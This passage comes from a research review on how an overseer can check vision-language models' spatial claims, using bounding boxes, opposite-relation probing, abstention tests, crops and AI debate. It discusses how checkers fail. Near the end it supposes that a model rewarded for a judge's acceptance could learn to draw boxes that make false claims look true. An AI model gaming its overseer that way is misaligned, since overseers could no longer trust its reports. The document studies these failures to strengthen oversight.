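With 312 items, a useless checker's AUROC would typically vary by about 0.03 by chance, so agreement with the boxes was no better than guessing. Yet removing the agreement score from the combined checker lowered its AUROC for BLIP-2 from 0.674 to 0.503. Removing the overlap lowered it to 0.612, and removing the model's own confidence lowered it only to 0.668.

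At the threshold Imran and Lee chose, the combined checker accepted only 26.1% of BLIP-2's correct answers, and 76.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### Why the boxes did no better than chance

The rule for choosing a relation may be part of the problem. In the example photograph, the ball's centre is 155 pixels to the right of the person's and 172.5 pixels below it. Because the vertical distance is larger, the rule gives "below", and a model's correct answer of "right" would not match.

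The way Imran and Lee marked the answers is probably a bigger problem. Each VSR item has a statement, such as "the bed is below the suitcase", and a label marking it true or false. They asked the model where the bed was, rather than whether the statement was true, and compared its answer with the statement. In one of their examples, the statement was false and the model answered "left", which they counted as correct because it didn't support "below". In another, the statement "the cat is above the toilet" was true and the model again answered "left", which they counted as wrong even though a cat can be both above a toilet and to the left of it.

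Suppose a model answers "left" for 100 pictures, and the statement for each picture uses "above". If half the statements are true, this method marks 50 answers right and 50 wrong, whether or not the objects were on the left. Even a perfect checker of "left" would have an AUROC of about 0.5, unless objects on the left also tended to be above. The same problem could help explain why both models were right about half the time.

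The program may also have differed from the published formula. In the cat example, the boxes gave "right", the opposite of the model's answer, so the agreement score should have been at most 0.2, but the paper lists 0.59. When the detector missed an object, the score should have been 0, yet the paper lists 0.26 in one case and 0.33 in another.

Imran and Lee argue that spatial relations are "objectively verifiable" because a program can find two objects and compare their positions. This claim is reasonable for left and right in the picture, but their experiment is weak evidence either way. The combined checker may have learned which kinds of picture tend to come with true statements. A fairer test would mark each answer by whether it was true of the picture.

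### Letting a language model weigh the evidence

*RelCheck* rewrites false claims instead of scoring them. It gives a language model, GPT-5.4, three layers of evidence about the picture:

- Facts about single objects, such as how many there are and what colour they are.
- Relations found by RelTR, a program that produces scene graphs.
- Relations calculated from the boxes of a detector.

The box rules have a dead zone of 8% of the picture's width or height, which is 80 columns in the example photograph. One box counts as "on/inside" another if it fits within the other box, with a tolerance of 5%.

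This last rule doesn't distinguish "on" from "inside", or either from "in front of". The instructions therefore tell GPT-5.4 to ignore the boxes when judging "in front of" and "behind", and when the boxes are the only evidence against a claim of "on", "under" or "behind".

A final filter blocks any rewrite that changes fewer than 3 characters or more than 50. It is meant to stop pointless edits and wholesale rewriting, but it would also block a correct change from "in" to "on", which changes only one character.

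The researchers tested *RelCheck* on the answers of LLaVA v1 13B, a 2023 model. The position test has 60 yes-or-no questions about left and right, two for each of 30 pictures. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no. The score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of pictures with both answers correct, so the maximum is 200. LLaVA alone scored 50. It got exactly one question right for every picture, so it must have given the same answer to both.

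| System | Position score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: facts about objects, corrected by GPT-5.4 mini | 103.3 | – |
| The same facts, corrected by GPT-5.4 | 105.0 | +1.7 |
| With relations from boxes added | 121.7 | +16.7 |
| With relations from RelTR added too | 135.0 | +13.3 |

The boxes account for about half of the 31.7-point gain over the baseline, and the stronger correcting model accounts for very little. The shares due to the boxes and to RelTR are less certain, because the researchers didn't test RelTR's relations without the boxes.

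The gain is also small. *RelCheck* got 45 of the 60 questions right, and the baseline got 40. The two systems disagreed on 21 questions, of which *RelCheck* got 13 right and the baseline 8. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 38% of the time. The paper reports a significant improvement from adding both kinds of relation (p = 0.025), but that result is for the whole test, which also covers existence, counting and colour.

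In the 8 cases where only the baseline was right, the boxes gave the correct relation, but GPT-5.4 failed to apply it because other evidence conflicted with it. A simple program that followed the boxes would have answered those questions correctly. For claims about left and right in the picture, an overseer should probably rely on the coordinate rule.

Rewriting claims also becomes riskier as models improve. *RelCheck*'s final answers were right 75% of the time, a big improvement for a model that was right 50% of the time. If the corrector made as many mistakes with a model that was right 98% of the time, it would introduce more errors than it fixed. With a strong model, it would be safer to flag the claim and ask for more evidence.

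Liu and colleagues use box geometry even more sparingly in *SEER*. Their rule covers only "left", "right", "inside" and "contains", and it abstains unless the layout is clear enough. It never judges "above" or "below", because the answer options also include "on", and vertical distance can't reliably tell these relations apart.

Most of the improvement in *SEER* came from a marked union crop. The program draws a red box labelled S around the subject and a blue box labelled O around the reference object, and the model answers from both this crop and the whole picture. On 2,434 questions about left, right, above and under, the full method raised the accuracy of three small models by 4 to 12 percentage points. If an AI overseer is allowed to see a union crop, marking the two objects on it would be an easy improvement to try.

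### Asking the model about the opposite relation

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, check a model's answer without any boxes, by asking the same model about the opposite relation. Suppose that it has answered "yes" to "Is the ball left of the person?" The checker also asks "Is the ball right of the person?" and measures the model's support for each relation:

support = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

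If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for "left" and 90% for "right", its support is 0.85 for "left" and 2.20 for "right". The opposite relation has more support, so the original answer, "left", is a strong candidate for rejection.

If the model answered "no", the checker looks for weak support for the claim or strong support for its opposite. It doesn't require both, because a claim and its opposite can both be false. For example, a mug beside a table is neither on it nor below it.

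A labelled sample then sets the threshold so that the checker accepts about 80% of answers. The same sample determines whether the checker should also use the model's ordinary confidence.

An overseer could use this method without seeing the image, because the model that answers the questions has it. However, the overseer would need access to the model's probabilities, and checking each claim takes about five calls to the model.

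Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on three small, openly available models. They used VSR and What'sUp, which pairs each picture with four statements, one of them true. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that were correct when the checker accepted answers based on the model's confidence alone, and when it used *RECAP*.

| Model | VSR, confidence | VSR, RECAP | What'sUp, confidence | What'sUp, RECAP |
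|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.6 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.1 | 66.8 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.4 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 58.6 |

The 51.4% accuracy for InternVL on What'sUp is almost the best that any checker could have achieved. Of all InternVL's answers, 58.8% were "yes" to a false statement. A checker that may reject only 20 answers in every 100 must accept at least 38.8 of these errors among the other 80, which limits the accuracy of the accepted answers to 51.5%. An overseer would need to reject far more of such a model's answers to get higher accuracy.

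There was more room for improvement with Qwen, the strongest of the three, which was wrong on about 217 of every 1,000 What'sUp statements. If *RECAP* rejected 200 of those 1,000 answers, it would catch about 103 of the errors, compared with 79 for confidence alone. It would still miss about half of the errors, and about half of the answers it rejected would be correct.

Liu and colleagues got better results here with a much simpler checker, a rule fitted to labelled examples using only the model's confidence and whether its answer was "yes" or "no". For Qwen on What'sUp, 94.0% of the answers the rule accepted were correct. The rule probably favours "no" answers because three-quarters of the statements are false, so it could do badly on a set of mostly true claims.

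Qwen often seemed able to identify the right relation even when it also accepted a wrong one. It said "yes" to an average of 1.8 of the four statements about each picture. But when Liu and colleagues took only the statement with the most support as its answer, that answer was correct 93.5% of the time. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking a model to choose between relations than by asking it to confirm one.

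In this experiment, checking a model's answers with its own evidence worked better than using a second model's. The AUROC for finding InternVL's false "yes" answers was 0.94 with its own evidence and 0.85 with Qwen's. For LLaVA, the figures were 0.91 and 0.79. Both models answered "yes" too readily, and a model's own probabilities may reveal this bias better than another model's do. The result might be different for a model whose main problem was misperceiving pictures, because it may repeat its mistake when it answers the follow-up question.

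The checker was weakest on depth, as boxes are. The next table shows, for the false depth statements in What'sUp, what share of the answers the checker accepted were a wrong "yes" from the model. Lower is better.

| Model | Confidence | Comparison with the opposite | Comparison only when the difference is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.5% | 27.3% | 17.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.3% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
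| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

Asking about the opposite relation made the checker worse for Qwen and slightly or moderately better for the other two models. Liu and colleagues suggest that viewpoint, size and occlusion make answers about both "in front of" and "behind" unreliable. Qwen's confidence was already informative, so replacing it with a noisy comparison lost information.

The version in the last column falls back on confidence when the two relations have similar support. It reversed most of the loss for Qwen but ranked the other two models' errors less well than the plain comparison did. Liu and colleagues therefore reported it as a diagnostic and didn't change their main method.

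### Recognising claims that the evidence can't settle

A checker that rejects its least trusted answers doesn't distinguish a claim that is probably false from one that nobody could judge. *SpaceConflict*, the test in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, makes this distinction by having models label each claim as supported, contradictory or unknown. These labels closely match the overseer's three verdicts, although the models also have pictures or video.

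To make an unknown claim, the researchers record which decisive evidence is missing and two ways of completing the scene that fit the available evidence, one making the claim true and the other making it false. The earlier argument about the ball works the same way, since a small ball in front of the person and a large one behind can have identical boxes.

A relation that is missing from the annotations can sometimes be inferred from other facts, such as a chain of "left of" relations, so it doesn't automatically count as unknown. Similarly, an object that is missing from one view may still be in the room.

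The table shows how often five models recognised each kind of claim. The figures for supported claims follow from the paper's averages, since the paper has equal numbers of supported and contradictory claims.

| Model | Supported (%) | Contradictory (%) | Unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2 | 1.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6 | 49.1 | 71.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 58.4 | 68.0 | 35.0 |
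| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.9 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.7 | 65.8 | 46.3 |

The paper lists 2,500 unknown claims, but its percentages fit a total of 2,300.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the highest score on unknown claims, but it detected almost no contradictions, so it would be useless as an overseer. Abstaining often is only valuable if the model can also give a verdict when the evidence allows one. A larger model does not necessarily abstain better. Qwen3.5-27B detected more contradictions than the 9B version but fewer unknown claims.

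The researchers also tested stronger models but don't give separate figures for unknown claims. Across all claims, GPT-5.4 was right 58.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%, both behind the openly available Qwen3.6-27B at 65.2%. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever a model offered it, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

Training can make a model abstain less often. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to report the positions and numbers of objects as well as to judge claims. The share of matched pairs in which it judged both the supported and the contradictory claim correctly rose from 44.5% to 86.8%. But its accuracy over all claims rose only from 56.5% to 58.3%, because it recognised fewer of the unknown ones. This is probably because, in the original split of the data, unknown claims made up less than 2% of the training set but 37% of the test set.

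Zhang and colleagues found that training had the opposite effect. Their images showed pairs of similar objects in computer-generated rooms, with the camera so close to the smaller object that it looked larger. The stronger the illusion, the more often models judged size by how large the objects appeared in the image. Training on ambiguous views greatly reduced these errors, but mainly because the models abstained more often, not because they worked out the true sizes. In both experiments, training changed how often the models gave an answer more than it improved their judgment of when to answer.

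Models may also fail to request the evidence they need. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the stronger models could often choose which of five views would best settle a question, but they did much worse when they first had to detect that the current view was unreliable. An overseer can avoid relying on models to detect this by deciding in advance which spatial relations need another view and always requesting one when a claim uses them. In these experiments, a better view helped much more than adding depth information to the misleading one.

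### Testing the checkers on current models

Nobody seems to have published a test of these checkers on the claims of a current frontier model. We would learn little from repeating the old tests, because *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were already close to perfect on What'sUp, where BLIP-2 had struggled. The closest recent evidence on abstention is the scanned-room test described earlier, in which models answered questions rather than checking another model's claims.

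A useful new test would have to be large. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 1.8% of the CV-Bench depth questions wrong. Researchers would need roughly 100 such mistakes to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of them a checker catches. At that error rate, they would have to collect and verify more than 5,000 claims. They would need fewer if they chose harder pictures, but the result might not apply to ordinary ones.

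## Can the overseer trust the boxes?

Suppose the photograph contains a second, smaller ball at columns 405 to 445, and the model's claim, "The ball is left of the person", is about that one. The claim would be true, because the person's box begins at column 450. But if the model drew its box around the larger ball, the coordinates would contradict a true claim.

Boxes can be wrong in several ways, and the overseer's chance of noticing depends on the kind of error.

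| Error | Example | Do the coordinates reveal it? | Do the crops reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The "mug" box surrounds a vase | Only if the size or position is odd | Usually |
| Wrong instance | The box surrounds the other ball | No | Only if the claim describes how the right ball looks |
| Swapped names | The ball's box has the label "person" | Sometimes, from the shape | Yes, unless the two objects look alike |
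| Loose edges | The box is 10 pixels too wide | No | Usually, if the crop extends beyond the box |
| Visible box taken for a full-extent one | The person's box stops at a bench | No | Often, but not how far the hidden part extends |
| No such object | The scene contains no mug | Rarely | Usually |

A box around the wrong instance is the hardest error to catch, because the crop still shows the kind of object that the label names. A crop of a blue ball reveals the mistake if the claim is about "the red ball", but not if it is about "the ball nearest the window", because the crop doesn't show where the other balls are.

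### How often do models draw the right box?

*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared many models and detectors on the same sets of pictures. The table shows F1, which here combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of objects found. GroundingDINO is the detector Imran and Lee used in their checker.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra, IoU at least 0.5 | GPT-6 Astra, IoU at least 0.95 | GroundingDINO, IoU at least 0.5 | GroundingDINO, IoU at least 0.95 |
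|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCOg) | 92.1 | 35.9 | 58.4 | 22.5 |
| Find all objects of common kinds (COCO) | 79.8 | 26.1 | 81.4 | 26.3 |
| Find all objects in crowded scenes (Dense200) | 86.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 13.7 |
| Find tiny objects (VisDrone) | 65.2 | 2.7 | 47.2 | 4.1 |

GPT-6 Astra usually finds the object that a phrase describes, but its boxes are seldom exact. The strict scores look worse than they are, though. If a box of width w is the right size but d pixels too far to one side, then

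IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

To reach 0.95, the person's box must be less than 4 pixels out of place, and the mug's box can be off by only about half a pixel. Few spatial claims depend on errors that small.

An IoU of 0.9 is a more useful standard, since it allows the person's box to be about 8 pixels out. In *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve*, Ma (2026) tested a vision-language model on 31,921 descriptions. The model reached an IoU of 0.5 on 88.5% of them but 0.9 on only 55.8%, so about a third of its boxes were roughly right but not accurate enough to reach 0.9. The edge error of 10 pixels assumed earlier is therefore realistic for an object as large as the person. Giving the model a second, enlarged view raised the share reaching 0.9 to 61.1%, but brought no overall gain at 0.9 on three older collections.

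A spatial claim needs two correct boxes. If a model gets each one right 92% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 85% of the time.

The errors may not be independent when one object helps to identify the other. A model looking for "the ball beside the person in red" might choose the wrong person and then the ball beside that person. Both boxes would fit the claim, so the overseer would not notice the mistake. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) broke complex descriptions into steps and required boxes at each one. It tested more than 20 models and found that they had trouble getting every step right, which tests that score only the last box would not show.

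Scores also fall when the picture contains look-alikes. For *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions with just enough detail to separate an object from a similar one of the same kind, and kept only those that three annotators agreed were correct and unambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 92.7% of the objects in RefCOCO, an older collection, but 58.3% of those in Ref-Adv. The newer Qwen3.5-397B found 68.0% on a public subset of Ref-Adv, and 56.6% when the picture contained at least seven other objects of the same kind. Today's strongest models may do better, but Dong and colleagues didn't test them.

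Part of the high score on the older collection, RefCOCO, comes from guessing which object annotators tend to describe. When Dong and colleagues replaced every description with "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B still chose the annotated object 35.1% of the time on RefCOCO, compared with 21.4% on their own test.

Models may also draw a box for something that isn't there. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 201 descriptions with a wrong detail, so that no object in the picture matches. Most of the 25 models tested never declined to draw a box, and the best one declined only 7.0% of the time. Those models ran without extended reasoning, and turning it on helped a little. In one example with reasoning, a model was given a description of a child in a long-sleeved shirt and black trousers. Its reasoning noted that the only similar child wore short sleeves and blue shorts and that the description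 might be mistaken, but the model boxed the child anyway.

Training can teach a model to decline descriptions that don't match the image. When Li and colleagues added false descriptions to the training data of Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of unmatched descriptions it declined rose from zero to as much as 27.9%. But its accuracy on the other questions fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower. The training method in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) also rewards the model for explaining which detail doesn't match. That explanation would be useful to an overseer, who could confirm it by looking at a crop.

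### Who should draw the boxes?

The easiest way to get boxes is from the model that made the claim, but one misperception can produce both a false claim and a box that agrees with it. If the model mistakes a round lamp on the left for the ball, its claim and its box will both put the ball on the left. The overseer could at least get the boxes before anyone asks the model about relations, so that it can't adjust them to fit its answer.

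A separate detector draws its boxes without being given the claim. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, GroundingDINO was as good as GPT-6 Astra at finding common kinds of objects but much worse at finding the particular object a phrase describes. An overseer should therefore ask the detector for every ball, not for "the ball beside the person". If it returns two balls, the model may have boxed the wrong one. One ball supports the claim and the other contradicts it, so the claim stays undetermined until the model identifies which ball the claim is about.

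Using a separate program to draw the boxes doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that judges claims about images and uses GroundingDINO to draw boxes only after it has reached a verdict. GroundingDINO searches for a phrase taken from the system's own justification, and the result can't change the verdict, so the boxes illustrate the answer without testing it.

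The third possible source is a second vision-language model, rewarded for finding mistakes in the first one's boxes. It can understand descriptions that a detector can't, and point out what the first model left out, such as the second ball. But it may also report a ball that isn't there, so the overseer needs a way to check its objections.

### Why two sources can make the same mistake

As with depth programs, a second source of boxes is less useful if its errors coincide with the first one's. If two programs each draw a wrong box 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if half of one program's errors are on pictures the other also gets wrong. Dong and colleagues found that models often choose the look-alike, so two mistaken programs could easily draw a box around the same wrong ball.

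Programs that look independent often share training material. According to *LOCUS* (2026), published grounding models train on the combined RefCOCO collections, which include images that also appear in the test sets. These models may all have learned the same annotators' habits, and their test scores may be too high. Programs can also share parts and labels. Yu and colleagues built their model from the image encoder of Kimi K3 and a Qwen language model, and several other models helped to label its training data. For an overseer, it would be a less independent check on a Qwen model's boxes than its different name suggests.

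Some pictures may be hard for every model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures how strongly a model's answers respond to changes in the image, such as blurring the relevant object. Models from different families tended to be insensitive on the same items, even though they shared no image-encoder weights. They could still have shared training data.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses a committee of five judge models from four families to find false statements about images. The researchers prepared three different training sets to make the judges' errors less alike. An overseer could likewise choose sources of boxes to make their errors less alike, but should measure how often the sources fail together on pictures with known answers.

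### Six pixels of a digit

The idea of a judge who rules on a picture from a few selected fragments comes from a proposal called debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI systems could argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly, while the person judges which gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

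Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels. Then two players who could see the whole digit took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels (%) | Honest player wins, liar can change the lie (%) | Honest player wins, liar commits first (%) |
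|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Better pixels explain only part of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. When the liar had to commit to a digit first, the judge compared only the two digits the players had named, which is easier than choosing among ten. The middle column is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because there any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. But the committed version was also harder for the honest player in one way, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and the liar won if any of them succeeded.

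Commitment also works well for boxes. A model that has to fix its boxes and frame of reference in advance can't move the ball's box or reinterpret "left" as the person's own left when somebody objects.

In the digit game, most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest player couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Boxes have the same limitation, since they mark what is present. An honest critic can't use a box to show that there is no second ball, or that nothing lies between the mug and the table. A crop of the image, however, can show an empty space.

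The biggest difference is that the players couldn't falsify a pixel, whereas a box is a statement by the model and can be false. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the revealed evidence can't be a lie. A crop is more like a pixel if trusted software cuts it from the original photograph at the stated coordinates. The player can still choose a misleading crop, but the opponent can answer with another.

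Irving and colleagues also built a version for people that puts the judge close to the overseer's position. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one true pixel. One player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the other that it is a blade of grass. They argue until they disagree about a single pixel, which one of them can then reveal. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they had played it only informally.

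### A judge who reads arguments about the picture

Adhikari and Lapata's text-only judge could not see the image. It read the arguments of two models that disagreed, and each model's description of the image. The models defended only answers they had given themselves. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single model, an arrangement called consultancy. The table shows the percentage of disputed questions answered correctly, averaged over three sets of questions.

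| Vision-language model | Its own answers | Judge with this model as the only adviser | Judge after debates involving this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Debate helped most when the adviser was weak, because the judge also saw a better model's arguments. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four models, debate was hardly better than consultancy. When one debater was much more accurate than the other, adding a judge could make the result worse. Some of the gains may have come from the judge's own knowledge, since many questions involved mathematics or college subjects.

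Relying on a single adviser was also dangerous because three of the four models persuaded the judge more often than they were right. In debates, how often they persuaded the judge was closer to their accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can still mislead the judge. They suggest giving future judges partial access to the image, which boxes and crops would provide.

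A text-only judge can also help choose between boxes if it can read the reasoning that led to them. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B answer each *GroundingME* question 16 times, then had a judge pick the answer with the best written reasoning. The model's average accuracy was 49.8%. Using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, without the picture, raised this to 52.7%. A judge given the picture but not the reasoning reached 52.2%, and one given both reached 54.3%. The text-only judge helped most on descriptions that matched nothing in the picture, raising accuracy from 5.7% to 15.4%. It could reject answers that included a box even though their reasoning had noted a mismatch.

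### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

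The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the two pairings where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it had started relying on the critic's word. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and these judges could see the whole problem.

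If the overseer can't see the image, the first condition should be easy to meet, because almost any competent critic that sees the photograph has more information than the overseer. The second is harder. The overseer can check the coordinates if the critic claims that the ball's box begins to the right of the person's, but if the critic claims that there is a second ball at columns 405 to 445, the overseer can only accept the claim or ask for a crop. One objection with one trusted crop may therefore be better than a long debate.

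### The missing experiment

There still seems to be no published experiment in which a judge who can't see the image rules on spatial claims from boxes or crops. The closest design is in *SciEGQA* (2025), where one model marks the relevant parts of a scientific document and another answers a question from crops of those parts. But its questions are about documents, not the relative positions of objects.

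A proper test would start with claims by a current model about ordinary photographs, each with a stated frame of reference. People who see the photographs would establish which claims are true. The same judge would then give one of the three verdicts on each claim, in separate trials with different evidence:

- the objects' names only
- boxes drawn by people
- boxes from the model that made the claim
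- boxes from a separate detector
- the model's boxes with crops cut by trusted software
- the model's boxes with one objection from a critic, supported by a crop
- the whole photograph

Comparing the trials with names only to those with the whole photograph would show how much there is to gain. In *The Cost of Language* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 93.7% of 79 multiple-choice questions with the image and 48.1% without it. The researchers had selected the questions and used different settings for the two runs, so the gap may not be typical. Nobody knows how much of such a gap two boxes would close.

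Comparing human-drawn boxes with the model's would show whether errors come from bad boxes or from bad reasoning about good ones. The researchers should report false claims caught, true claims rejected and undetermined verdicts separately, since a judge that accepts everything could look accurate. They should also repeat the test with a model that is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its claim. That model might learn to draw whatever boxes make its claims look true, whereas an honest model's box errors are mostly accidents.
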